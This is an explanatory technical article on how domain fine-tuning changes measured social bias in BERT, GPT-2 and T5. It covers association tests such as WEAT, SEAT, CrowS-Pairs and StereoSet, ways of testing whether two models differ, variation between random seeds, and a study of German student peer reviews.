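# How fine-tuning on domain text changes measured social bias in BERT, T5 and GPT-2

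## Pretrained models, further training and tests of association

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a large, general body of writing such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. As it learns which words go together, it also learns patterns in how people write about one another. In many models, the representations of male names are closer to those of "salary" and "office" than the representations of female names are, while female names are closer to "home" and "relatives". Since about 2016, researchers have built tests to measure these differences, and most papers call the result a measure of social bias.

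Organisations that work with specialised text often train a pretrained model further before they use it. A hospital might train one on clinical notes, for example, or a law firm on court opinions. The extra training changes the model's internal numbers, including those used to compute bias scores, so the scores sometimes rise and sometimes fall. A higher score may mean that the model has become more prejudiced, but that conclusion needs an argument, because scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with social groups. Most experiments on the question date from 2020 to 2024 and used BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which are tiny by the standards of 2026. Researchers use these models partly because they are small enough to download, retrain on a single graphics card and examine internally.

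### What BERT, GPT-2 and T5 learn to predict

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanks. The training program hides about 15% of the word pieces in a passage, and BERT uses the text on both sides of each blank to give every entry in its vocabulary a probability. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the hidden word piece more probable. The two standard sizes have 110 million and 340 million weights.

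GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts each word using only the words before it. In "___ is a programmer", BERT's probability for "he" takes account of "programmer", but GPT-2 computes its probability for "he" before the profession appears. To measure how the profession affects GPT-2's choice of pronoun, researchers must therefore reword the sentence so that the profession comes first.

T5, another Google model from 2019, has an encoder that processes input text and a decoder that generates output text. In pretraining, a program replaces each of several short runs of words in a passage with a numbered marker, and the decoder generates the missing runs in order. Because input and output are both plain text, users can retrain T5 to translate, summarise or classify without adding new parts.

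Several bias tests need a word vector, a list of several hundred numbers that stands for a word. GloVe, a system from 2014, stores one fixed vector per word, which researchers can look up. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 compute a new vector for every position in every sentence, and another at every layer, so researchers must choose which to use. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) placed words in short template sentences and took the output of BERT's final layer. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used one vector for a whole sentence. For BERT, this was the vector at a special marker that starts every input. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, it was the vector at the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. The 2022 paper that introduced *MABEL*, a method for reducing gender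 bias, passes BERT's start-marker vector through one more layer before measuring bias. T5 has no start marker, and researchers often average its encoder's output over the pieces of a word or over the sentence. All three models also have a fixed table of input vectors, which researchers can read without giving the model a sentence.

### Domain fine-tuning and task fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further. In task fine-tuning, the model learns from labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, to produce the label. In domain fine-tuning, the model continues its pretraining task on unlabelled text from one field or group of authors. For example, BERT fills in blanks in hospital notes, and GPT-2 predicts the next word of a court opinion. Many papers call domain fine-tuning continued pretraining or domain-adaptive pretraining. Task fine-tuning often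 follows it.

Researchers take the extra step to improve accuracy. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested it on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT that learned by the same blank-filling method from over 160 gigabytes of text. They trained four copies further, each for one pass through a different corpus: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news, or Amazon reviews. Then they fine-tuned each copy on two classification tasks from its field and compared it with a RoBERTa fine-tuned without the extra training. The extra training raised the score from 63.0 to 75.4 out of 100 for sorting citations in research papers by purpose, and from 81.9 to 84.2 for labelling relations between chemicals and proteins. The score for sorting news stories by topic stayed at 93.9.

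The gains from further training depend on the content of the new text, not just on the extra training. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by adapting RoBERTa to a field unrelated to each task. The adapted model did worse than the unadapted one on five of the eight tasks, equally well on one and slightly better on two. The largest drop, ten points on detecting partisan news, comes from a test set of only 65 articles, so its size deserves little weight. It also matters how much the new text differs from the original training text. RoBERTa's average error in filling blanks fell from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers, whose vocabulary overlaps little with the original training text. On news, which RoBERTa had already seen plenty of, the error rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16.

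Training a model further on biomedical text can also change its social associations, because the weights that change as it gets better at biomedical prose are the same ones that place "nurse" nearer to "she" or to "he".

Corpus size needs to be considered, though. Even the smallest of the four corpora, the Amazon reviews, held about 2.1 billion word pieces. *Bias at a Second Glance* (Wambsganss, Swamy and colleagues, 2022) compared all three model types before and after further training. Its models made ten passes over 9,165 German student reviews averaging 220 words, or roughly two million words in total. That is closer to what Gururangan and colleagues call task-adaptive pretraining, in which the model makes many passes over the small unlabelled text of a single task. They found this method, which takes less compute, surprisingly effective, and on five of the eight tasks it beat pretraining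 on the full domain corpus.

Fine-tuning can also be a mix of the two kinds. Wambsganss and colleagues trained BERT to fill in blanks and GPT-2 to generate text, but they trained T5 to translate the reviews from English into German. Translation needs pairs of inputs and correct outputs, so the T5 run is partly task fine-tuning, and a difference between T5 and the other two could come from the training method as easily as from the model.

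### Association bias and unequal treatment

Association bias is a difference in how closely a model links two social groups with two sets of words. Researchers can measure it in the model's vectors or probabilities, even if the model has never been put to use. Unequal treatment happens to people, for example when a system ranks women's job applications below those of equally qualified men or grades one group's essays more harshly.

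Biased associations in a model can lead to biased decisions. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) explain that if words for women seldom occur near engineering professions in the training text, a hiring tool built on the resulting model is likely to rank male candidates for an engineering post higher. But at each step between the training text and the decision, something can weaken or reverse this effect, such as the labelled data for the task or the rule that turns a score into a decision.

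An association can also be accurate. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) measured how strongly GloVe's vectors for 50 occupations were associated with female words. The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from American labour statistics. A model without this association would contain less information about the American workforce, and whether that is desirable depends on what the model is for. The paper calls an association "stereotyped" when it derives from parts of human culture known to lead to harm, and reserves "prejudiced" for actions based on the association.

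Early evidence for the connection in practice was thin. Kurita and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to predict which of two named people, if either, a pronoun refers to. The training set held equal numbers of male and female pronouns, yet the classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. For female pronouns, this probability tended to rise with how male-associated the passage's topic was, with a rank correlation of 0.207. Kurita and colleagues describe this correlation as high. It is statistically significant, but it accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks.

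Papers do not always distinguish between performance gaps and word associations. Wambsganss and colleagues define algorithmic bias as a gap in a model's performance between groups of people, but they measure associations between words.

### WEAT and its effect size

Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the psychological test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and most are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. WEAT uses the similarity of word vectors instead of reaction time. It compares how strongly two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, are associated with two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. In the test used most often in studies of gender, $X$ contains eight male names (such as John, Paul and Mike), $Y$ eight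 female names, $A$ eight career words and $B$ eight family words.

The calculation starts from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(w,a)=\frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

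Next comes the association of a single target word $w$, which is its average similarity to the words in $A$ minus its average similarity to the words in $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

For "John", a positive value means that the name lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

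$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the averages of $s$ over the names in $X$ and $Y$, so the numerator is the difference between the male and female averages. The denominator, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of $s$ over all the names in both sets.

For example, suppose the two names in $X$ have associations of 0.10 and 0.12, and the two in $Y$ have 0.04 and 0.06. The averages are 0.11 and 0.05, so the gap is 0.06. The average of all four is 0.08, and the four values differ from it by 0.02, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.02. The average of the squared differences is 0.001, and its square root is about 0.0316. Dividing 0.06 by 0.0316 gives an effect size of about 1.90.

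That is close to the largest value possible. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that $d$ always lies between −2 and +2 when $X$ and $Y$ are the same size. The squared standard deviation is the sum of the square of half the gap and the average squared scatter of words around their own set's average. In the example these are 0.03² and 0.01², which add up to 0.001. The standard deviation can therefore never be smaller than half the gap, and $d$ reaches 2 only when there is no scatter within either set.

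All four numbers in the example are positive, so the names in $Y$ also lean towards career words, though less than those in $X$. The value of $d$ does not show this. It would also still be 1.90 if every association shrank to a tenth of its size, so comparing $d$ before and after training would miss such a change.

The bounds hold for the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Some software divides by one less, which lowers the four-word example to 1.64 and its ceiling to 1.73. With sixteen names the difference is only about 3%, but it can be mistaken for a change in bias if two studies used different code.

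Caliskan and colleagues test significance by dividing the target words into every possible pair of equal sets and counting how often the gap in association exceeds the observed one. Four target words allow only six splits, so even a perfect separation has a one in six probability of arising by chance, and an effect size of 1.90 may not be statistically significant. Eight names in each set allow 12,870 splits, which makes a perfect separation by chance far less likely.

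On GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web, Caliskan and colleagues found $d$ = 1.81 for male and female names on career and family, and 1.41 for European American and African American names on pleasant and unpleasant words. They also ran control tests with no social content, such as flowers against insects, which gave 1.50. These showed that the method picks up associations nobody disputes. After fine-tuning, control tests can also show that scores are shifting in general, not only on the social tests. The WEAT figures are not comparable with those from people, such as 0.72 for career and family, because the human effect size is divided by the spread across subjects and the WEAT effect size by the spread across words.

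### Tests for models that work on whole sentences

May and colleagues adapted WEAT to sentence models as the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. They put each target and attribute word into templates with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", took one vector per sentence and applied the same formula for $d$. BERT appeared almost unbiased. Its effect size for male and female names with career and family words was 0.08, compared with 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors. May and colleagues cautioned that the test can detect a bias but cannot show that there is none. The results were also inconsistent. The gender tests for mathematics against arts and science against arts should give similar results, but for BERT one was highly significant and the other was not significant. They suspected that this was partly because cosine similarity is a poor measure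 for such models. The choice of vector may also matter. Kurita and colleagues used other templates and BERT's final-layer word vectors and got 0.50 on the career–family test, though this was still not significant.

Kurita and colleagues' own answer was to drop the vectors and use BERT's predictions, in what is now known as the log-probability score. It takes four steps:

1. Write a simple sentence with a group word and an attribute, such as "he is a programmer".
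2. Hide the group word and record the probability $p_{\text{tgt}}$ that BERT gives "he" in "___ is a programmer".
3. Hide the profession as well and record the probability $p_{\text{prior}}$ of "he" in "___ is a ___".
4. Compute $\log(p_{\text{tgt}}/p_{\text{prior}})$.

A positive result means that the profession made "he" more likely than it was already, and a negative one that it made "he" less likely. Subtracting the result for "she" gives the bias for that profession. The third step, the prior correction, is needed because "he" may be the more common word whatever the profession. Suppose BERT gives "he" 0.6 and "she" 0.1 with "programmer" visible, and 0.4 and 0.2 with the profession hidden. "He" is then six times as likely as "she" with the profession visible but already twice as likely with it hidden, so the profession accounts for the remaining factor of three, a score of about 1.10.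 The correction is even more useful after domain fine-tuning, since a corpus full of female patients would raise the probability of "she" in every sentence.

With this score, Kurita and colleagues found significant effects in all five WEAT categories they tried, including one of 1.13 for career and family, in the same BERT model whose vectors had shown none. The score suits models that fill blanks, so *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) adapts it to next-word models by comparing a prompt containing the word of interest with the same prompt containing a neutral word instead. Bartl and colleagues found that the score suits English but not German, where the noun for a profession usually already marks gender.

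CrowS-Pairs replaces templates with sentences that crowdworkers wrote. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, collected 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, in which the two sentences differ only in the words that identify a group. One pair remarks on an important discovery that nobody would expect from a female astrophysicist, or from a male one. The scoring keeps the group words in view and hides the shared words one at a time, adding up the log-probabilities BERT gives them:

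$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{u\in U}\log P(u\mid U_{\setminus u},M)$$

$U$ stands for the shared words and $M$ for the ones that differ. A model's result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, so 50 is ideal. BERT scored 60.5 overall and 58.0 on the 262 gender pairs, where one percentage point is fewer than three pairs. The method cannot be applied unchanged to GPT-2, which works from left to right and cannot use later words. Researchers who use it with GPT-2 generally compare the probabilities of whole sentences, so the frequency of the group words again affects the result.

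The benchmark is still used, with corrections. *AmchiBias* (2026) is a set of sentence pairs about Goan identity groups in English and Konkani. When a word is split into pieces, its corrected score also hides the later pieces, which would otherwise help the model guess the hidden piece. It also checks whether the model can tell sense from nonsense, since a model that handles a language badly will also score near 50. The same check would be useful after fine-tuning on a narrow domain corpus, which might move a score towards 50 by damaging the model's general English.

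StereoSet had such a check from the beginning. Its 16,995 items, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, each offer three continuations. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage of items in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, again with 50 as the ideal. The language modelling score, $lms$, is the percentage in which a meaningful option beats the meaningless one. Nadeem and colleagues combine them:

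$$icat=lms\times\frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

The smaller BERT, with an $lms$ of 85.4 and an $ss$ of 58.3, has a combined score of 71.2, and the smallest GPT-2 has 73.0. The combined score can rise because a model has become less stereotyped or because it has become more fluent, so the two components are more informative than the combined score when comparing a model with its retrained copy.

Nangia and colleagues had doubts about StereoSet. They gave samples from both datasets to new annotators, who judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items valid and 62% of StereoSet's. They also objected to StereoSet's scoring, which compares the probabilities of the words that differ, so a word can score higher simply because it is common. This objection is stronger for models trained further on specialised text, because training on hospital notes, for example, will make some adjectives far more probable in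 almost any sentence, whoever the sentence is about.

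## How scores are compared before and after fine-tuning

In a before-and-after study, researchers measure a pretrained model's bias, fine-tune the model on domain text, measure its bias again and subtract one score from the other. The difference is informative only if both measurements follow the same procedure, but a bias test has many settings that a researcher can change without noticing.

### What has to stay the same

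The measurements before and after fine-tuning need the same word lists, sentence templates, layer and pooling method (the rule for combining several vectors into one). May and colleagues compared male and female names on words for competence in a single BERT model, without retraining it, and found that the effect size depended heavily on the sentence format. It was −0.81 for the words on their own, 0.39 in templates with almost no content, and 1.17 in sentences that described the person as an engineer. A study that used single words before fine-tuning and sentences afterwards could therefore report a large shift in a model that had not changed.

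SEAT scores can also depend on which vector is used. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021, *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*) ran SEAT twice on the same BERT models, once with the vector at the start marker and once with the vectors of the target words, and often got different results for the same model.

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into word pieces, can change bias scores. Some teams add specialist terms to a model's vocabulary before domain fine-tuning, or switch to a tokenizer built for the field. A name that was one piece may then become three, so its vector becomes an average of three vectors. CrowS-Pairs scores also change, because they add up one log-probability per piece.

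Even with all these settings fixed, cosine similarities from two models may not be fully comparable. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* that fine-tuning can reshape the whole space of vectors. A rotation would not affect the similarities, because it preserves every angle. But if training stretches some directions more than others, angles change throughout the space, including those between words unrelated to social groups.

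To compare models, Jeliński and colleagues describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. Each model computes these similarities from its own vectors, so the tenth number is always the similarity to the tenth anchor, whichever model produced it. They then measure whether sentences about a group lie closer to positive or to negative sentences, and subtract the base model's result from the fine-tuned model's. A negative difference means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

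The method was tested on Mistral, Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned on harmful text, harmless text or both. In 15 of 18 settings, the difference correlated with changes in the bias of the models' output. On two of the three benchmarks, it identified the models whose bias had increased better than a SEAT-based measure did. The harmful text was chosen deliberately, though, and the method may work less well for the smaller shifts expected from fine-tuning on hospital notes or student reviews.

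### Signed change, absolute change and change of sign

There are three common ways to describe how an effect size has moved:

- The signed change is $d_{\text{after}}-d_{\text{before}}$.
- The change in absolute size is $|d_{\text{after}}|-|d_{\text{before}}|$.
- A change of sign means that the association has reversed direction.

The signed change in a score can differ widely from the change in its absolute size. On the control test of flowers against insects, Wambsganss and colleagues measured −0.22 for German BERT before fine-tuning and 0.23 afterwards. The signed change is a considerable 0.45, but the absolute size grew by only 0.01. The sign also flipped, because insects were slightly closer to the pleasant words before fine-tuning and flowers were slightly closer afterwards.

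The signed change in a score shows whether training altered an association, while comparing absolute sizes shows whether the model is now further from neutral. Confusing the two leads to mistakes with negative scores. A move from −0.5 to −0.4 is a positive signed change, so a chart of signed changes shows it as an increase, although the association has become weaker. A change of sign means little if both scores are so close to zero that chance could explain them. The same distinction applies to paired-sentence benchmarks, where neutral is 50%. A model that moves from 46% to 54% has changed direction but is just as far from neutral.

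Absolute values cause a further problem when researchers average over several training runs. Suppose one run gives an effect size of +0.2 and another gives −0.2. The signed average is 0, as expected from a model with no consistent association, but the average of the absolute values is 0.2, which looks like a small bias.

More runs do not help. If the scores vary around zero in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute score settles at

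$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

A standard deviation of 0.25 therefore produces an apparent bias of 0.2. If fine-tuning doubled that standard deviation, the apparent bias would also double, to 0.4, even with no real association before or after.

The remedy is to average each test's signed scores over the runs before taking the absolute value. Researchers should also report the spread, because the average could be zero even when individual runs have strong associations in opposite directions.

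### Testing whether two models differ

The permutation test usually used with WEAT and SEAT reshuffles the names between the two groups and applies to one model at a time. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the model's score differs from zero, but not that it differs from another model's score.

With eight names in each group, an effect size of 0.9 gives a p-value of about 0.04, and an effect size of 0.8 gives about 0.06. If a model's effect size fell from 0.9 to 0.8, its bias would go from significant to not significant even though the effect size had hardly changed. If it fell from 1.8 to 1.0, the bias would be significant both times, despite the much larger fall.

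Researchers can adapt the test to compare two models. For each name $w$, they compute how much its association changed:

$$\delta(w)=s_{\text{after}}(w,A,B)-s_{\text{before}}(w,A,B)$$

They then shuffle these changes between the male and female names. If the real difference between the groups' average changes is larger than nearly all the shuffled differences, training affected the two groups differently. This tests the raw gap in association, before it is divided by the standard deviation to give $d$.

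Nine association tests on three models make 27 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two would be significant by chance. May and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires smaller p-values when a study runs more tests.

#### The Wilcoxon test for sentence scores

Some measures, such as the log-probability score, give a number for every sentence. Because both models score the same sentences, each sentence can serve as its own comparison. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works as follows:

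1. Subtract each sentence's score before training from its score after training.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, and separately those of the negative ones.
4. Work out how likely such an uneven split would be if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

Suppose the scores for five sentences change by +0.3, +0.1, −0.2, +0.5 and +0.4. The one negative change is the second smallest in size, so the negative ranks add up to 2 and the positive ranks to 13. Of the 32 possible combinations of signs, six give rank sums at least this uneven, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. The four increases are therefore weak evidence of a general rise.

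The test assumes that the sentences are independent, and template sentences often are not. Twenty templates containing "nurse" provide much less information than twenty professions, because anything unusual about "nurse" affects all twenty templates. A safer method is to average over each profession's templates first, then test one difference per profession.

#### McNemar's test for pair preferences

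CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet reduce each item to a choice between a stereotyped sentence and an alternative. McNemar's test compares two sets of such choices. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60 of 100 pairs before fine-tuning and in 55 afterwards:

| | Stereotyped after | Not stereotyped after | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Stereotyped before** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Not stereotyped before** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
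| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The 75 pairs on which the model's preference stayed the same do not affect the result. The test uses only the 15 pairs that switched away from the stereotype and the 10 that switched towards it:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(15-10)^2}{15+10}=1$$

A statistic of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.32, so the fall from 60 to 55 is not significant at the 0.05 level. To be significant, the statistic would have to exceed 3.84, which would require at least 18 of the 25 switches to go in the same direction.

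The totals alone are therefore not enough to judge a change. A fall from 60 to 55 could also come from five switches away and none towards, which gives a statistic of 5. The formula is unreliable with so few switches, but an exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.06, which is much stronger evidence than in the first case. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper publishes only the two percentages.

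### Zalkikar and Chandra's retraining score

McNemar's test counts a pair of sentences only when retraining changes which one the model prefers. Zalkikar and Chandra (2025), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, introduced a score that counts smaller shifts in preference by comparing a retrained model with its own base model on every pair.

They start by measuring how well a model predicts each sentence. They hide one word at a time and compare the model's first choice with the word that was actually there:

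$$\Delta P(w)=\log P(\text{first choice})-\log P(\text{actual word})$$

The first measure is zero if the model's first choice is correct, and it grows as the actual word becomes less probable. The sentence's score is the average over all its words. A second measure, ΔPA, also weights each word by attention, which is how heavily the model draws on that word when processing the sentence. A third, CRR, is one minus the reciprocal of the actual word's rank among the model's predictions, so it is 0 for the first choice, 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the fifth. CRRA combines rank with attention.

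For each pair $i$, the model's preference $D(i)$ is the prediction error on the alternative sentence minus the error on the stereotyped one. A higher value means a stronger preference for the stereotype. The retraining score is the percentage of pairs for which this preference increased:

$$BSRT=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[D_{\text{retrained}}(i)>D_{\text{base}}(i)\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. A score above 50 means most pairs moved towards the stereotype. A pair that goes from −0.4 to −0.1 counts, although the model still prefers the alternative. A tiny movement counts as much as a large one, so the score measures how widespread a shift is and not how big it is.

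Zalkikar and Chandra tested their measures on models whose bias they had shifted in a known direction. They made two copies of BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller "distilled" version of each. They retrained one copy on the stereotyped sentences from CrowS-Pairs and the other on the matching sentences about advantaged groups. They used 80% of each copy's 1,508 sentences for training, with 30 passes through the data, and the rest for validation. The retraining score should be above 50 for the first copy and below 50 for the second. With four models, two copies of each and nine kinds of bias, they had 72 directions to check.

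ΔP, ΔPA and CRR were right all 72 times, and CRRA was right 71 times. Among the older measures, CrowS-Pairs' own scoring was right in 94% of cases. AUL, which gives the model the sentence with nothing hidden, was right in 93%, and a version of AUL with attention weights was right in 88%.

The new measures also gave clearer results. For BERT trained on stereotypes, retraining scores ranged from 72.5 (gender) to 90.8 (age) with ΔP, and from 46.0 to 66.0 with CrowS-Pairs' scoring. The 46.0, for physical appearance, was in the wrong direction.

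The gap in accuracy is less certain than it looks from the percentages. CrowS-Pairs' scoring made four mistakes and ΔP made none, but that difference is not significant at the 5% level (exact McNemar test, p = 0.125). Only the attention-weighted version of AUL, with nine mistakes, is clearly worse than ΔP. The 72 cases also come from just eight retrained models, so they are not independent.

A bigger limitation is that Zalkikar and Chandra trained and tested the models on the same sentences. After 30 passes, a model can predict a sentence well because it has memorised the wording. In the paper's example from the distilled BERT, the stereotyped sentence describes a black man with a bad temper. Training reduced ΔP for this sentence from 0.915 to below 0.001. ΔP also fell, from 0.881 to 0.295, for the same sentence about a white man, which was not in this copy's training data. The model had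 learned most of the wording the two sentences share, but it had learned the exact training sentence even better.

The experiment therefore shows only that the measures can detect which of two sentences a model was trained on. A study of hospital notes or court opinions needs measures that can detect a new association in sentences the model has never seen. A stronger check would be to train the model on some of the pairs and report scores only for the others.

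Zalkikar and Chandra also used McNemar's test, and the two methods sometimes gave different results. After distilled RoBERTa was trained on stereotypes, 80% of the 60 disability pairs moved towards the stereotype by the AUL measure. The change was not significant under McNemar's test, because that test counts only the pairs on which the model's preference switched.

### Variation between training runs

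The tests above can show that two particular models differ, but not that the domain text caused the difference, because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, determines a model's initial weights in pretraining and the order of its training text. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still have different bias scores.

Aribandi and colleagues trained five copies of the smaller BERT on the same text with different seeds. The average CrowS-Pairs gender score was 58.2, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For religion, which has only 105 pairs, the standard deviation was 8.0 points. SEAT was even less stable, with some effect sizes positive for one copy and negative for another. Yet the five copies were almost equally good at ordinary tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on classifying film reviews as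 positive or negative.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a newer type of model. It tested ten versions of Pythia, a next-word model with 410 million weights, that *PolyPythias* (2025) had released for studying the effects of seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points and a range of 3.94 points, but scores for physical appearance had a range of 19.44 points. A study that reports a ten-point shift in one small category needs to rule out chance before it attributes the shift to the new text.

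*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that inconsistent scores might come from an unreliable test or from real differences in the associations the models learned. Either way, a result from a single run may not hold for the next one.

A model and its fine-tuned copy share a starting point, so part of the pretraining seed's effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Variation between pretrained models is therefore not quite the right standard for judging a change from fine-tuning. The most direct approach is to repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than social stereotypes. Three runs on the same instruction data sometimes gave very different results, with a bias close to zero in one run and much higher in another. Averages over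 the three runs were more dependable.

#### The MultiBERTs gender study

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, so that other researchers could separate the effects of a method from the peculiarities of one model. As an example, they measured gender bias about occupations. They trained classifiers on each model's vectors to decide whether a pronoun refers to a person named by occupation, such as a doctor or a nurse. For each of 60 occupations, they measured how much the pronoun's gender affected the decision. The bias score was the correlation between these effects and American statistics on the share of women in each job.

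This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 models, depending on the seed, so a researcher who tested only one model could have found almost no bias or a great deal.

Sellam and colleagues then trained every model for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, a form of counterfactual substitution. The correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 after this training, which overlaps with the original range. But the correlation fell for most of the models, and the average dropped from 0.423 to 0.261.

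They tested this decrease with the Multi-Bootstrap, which randomly samples the 25 models and the 60 occupations 1,000 times, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the average change each time. Each model stays paired with its own retrained copy, so differences between starting points do not obscure the effect. The average decrease was 0.162, with a p-value of 0.001.

Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text, and these models' average correlation was lower by a further 0.064. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they sampled only the models but 0.132 when they also sampled the occupations, so the apparent improvement might not hold for another set of occupations.

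### The missing control: training on neutral text

Even a comparison of 25 model pairs cannot establish whether the content of the new text caused a shift. The retrained MultiBERTs received 50,000 extra training steps as well as text with swapped pronouns, so the extra steps could have caused some of the fall in average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261. The models trained from scratch had the same number of steps as the originals and an average correlation of only 0.192, which suggests that the extra steps do not explain the whole fall. However, their training also hid fewer words in each passage, which could have affected the correlation.

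Most studies of domain fine-tuning compare a retrained model only with the original, but they also need to compare it with a third model that has trained for just as long on neutral text. This comparison is different from a control test such as flowers against insects, which uses neutral words to measure the same retrained model.

Suppose a base model has an effect size of 0.50. It rises to 0.80 after training on court opinions, and to 0.70 after equally long training on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The court opinions account for only 0.10 of the rise of 0.30. The base score cancels out of this calculation:

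$$(0.80-0.50)-(0.70-0.50)=0.80-0.70=0.10$$

The control may be unnecessary if more training on ordinary text leaves a finished model's scores roughly unchanged. Overall scores give this some support, since Yahia and colleagues found that they rose early in pretraining and then stayed fairly level.

Scores for individual words are less steady. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, tracked BERT and RoBERTa through continued training on their original text. For 923 professions, they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In the second half of RoBERTa's training, long after its prediction error had levelled off, this ratio kept changing for every profession, with a standard deviation over time between 21% and 95% of its average. Tang and Jiang conclude that such fluctuations undermine attempts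 to identify the biases of a corpus by training a model on it.

Their results also suggest that the prior correction in the log-probability score needs care. The prior probabilities came from a single template and varied widely between runs. An error in them shifts all the professions' scores together, which could look like a general change in gender bias.

A neutral-text control is not difficult to set up, and the 2023 paper *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* includes one for models that process pictures with captions. One set of models trained for an extra pass through the data while a program replaced more and more of the gendered words in the captions, changing "a woman walking her dog" to "a person walking their dog", for example. Another set trained for an extra pass with the original captions. Comparing the two sets separates the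 effect of the new wording from the effect of additional training.

The choice of neutral text for the control depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. More of the original pretraining text would show the effect of extra training. Text from the same field that doesn't mention people, such as equipment manuals for a study of hospital notes, would also show the effect of specialist vocabulary and style. Either control needs several seeds and the same number of training steps and learning rate as the domain fine-tuning.

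## German student reviews: one corpus, three models

To compare BERT, T5 and GPT-2 fairly, Wambsganss and colleagues used the same training text and the same tests for all three. The text came from peer reviews that German-speaking university students wrote between 2015 and 2019. Each student handed in a business model, received reviews from fellow students and handed in a revised version. The reviews discussed strengths and weaknesses and made recommendations, and the recipients rated how helpful they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The 610 students wrote 9,165 reviews, or about 15 each.

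A model trained on such text could help students write reviews, and *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023) later tested that use. In the 2022 study, Wambsganss and colleagues looked for associations in the reviews, in the pretrained German models, and in the same models after ten passes of fine-tuning on the reviews. If the reviews linked men with careers, for example, and the models' scores moved in that direction after fine-tuning, the corpus would be the obvious explanation.

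### What the reviews contain

The reviews contained very little that the tests could detect. One way to look for associations in a text is to count how often the target words occur near the attribute words. On their conference poster, Wambsganss and colleagues report only six such co-occurrences in all 9,165 reviews, across all nine tests. Each test has four combinations to count, such as male names with career words and male names with family words, so at least 30 of the 36 combinations must have had a count of zero.

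Students reviewing business plans have little reason to mention people's first names, and even less to mention insects or weapons. The counts are therefore too small to show a bias or to rule one out.

The second method trained GloVe vectors on the reviews alone. GloVe can link two words that never occur together if they have similar neighbours, so it can find associations that direct counts miss. Only one of the nine tests stood out. It compared male and female names on their association with career and family words, and its effect size was −0.75. If the word sets are in their usual order, the negative sign means female names were closer to the career words, the opposite of the stereotype.

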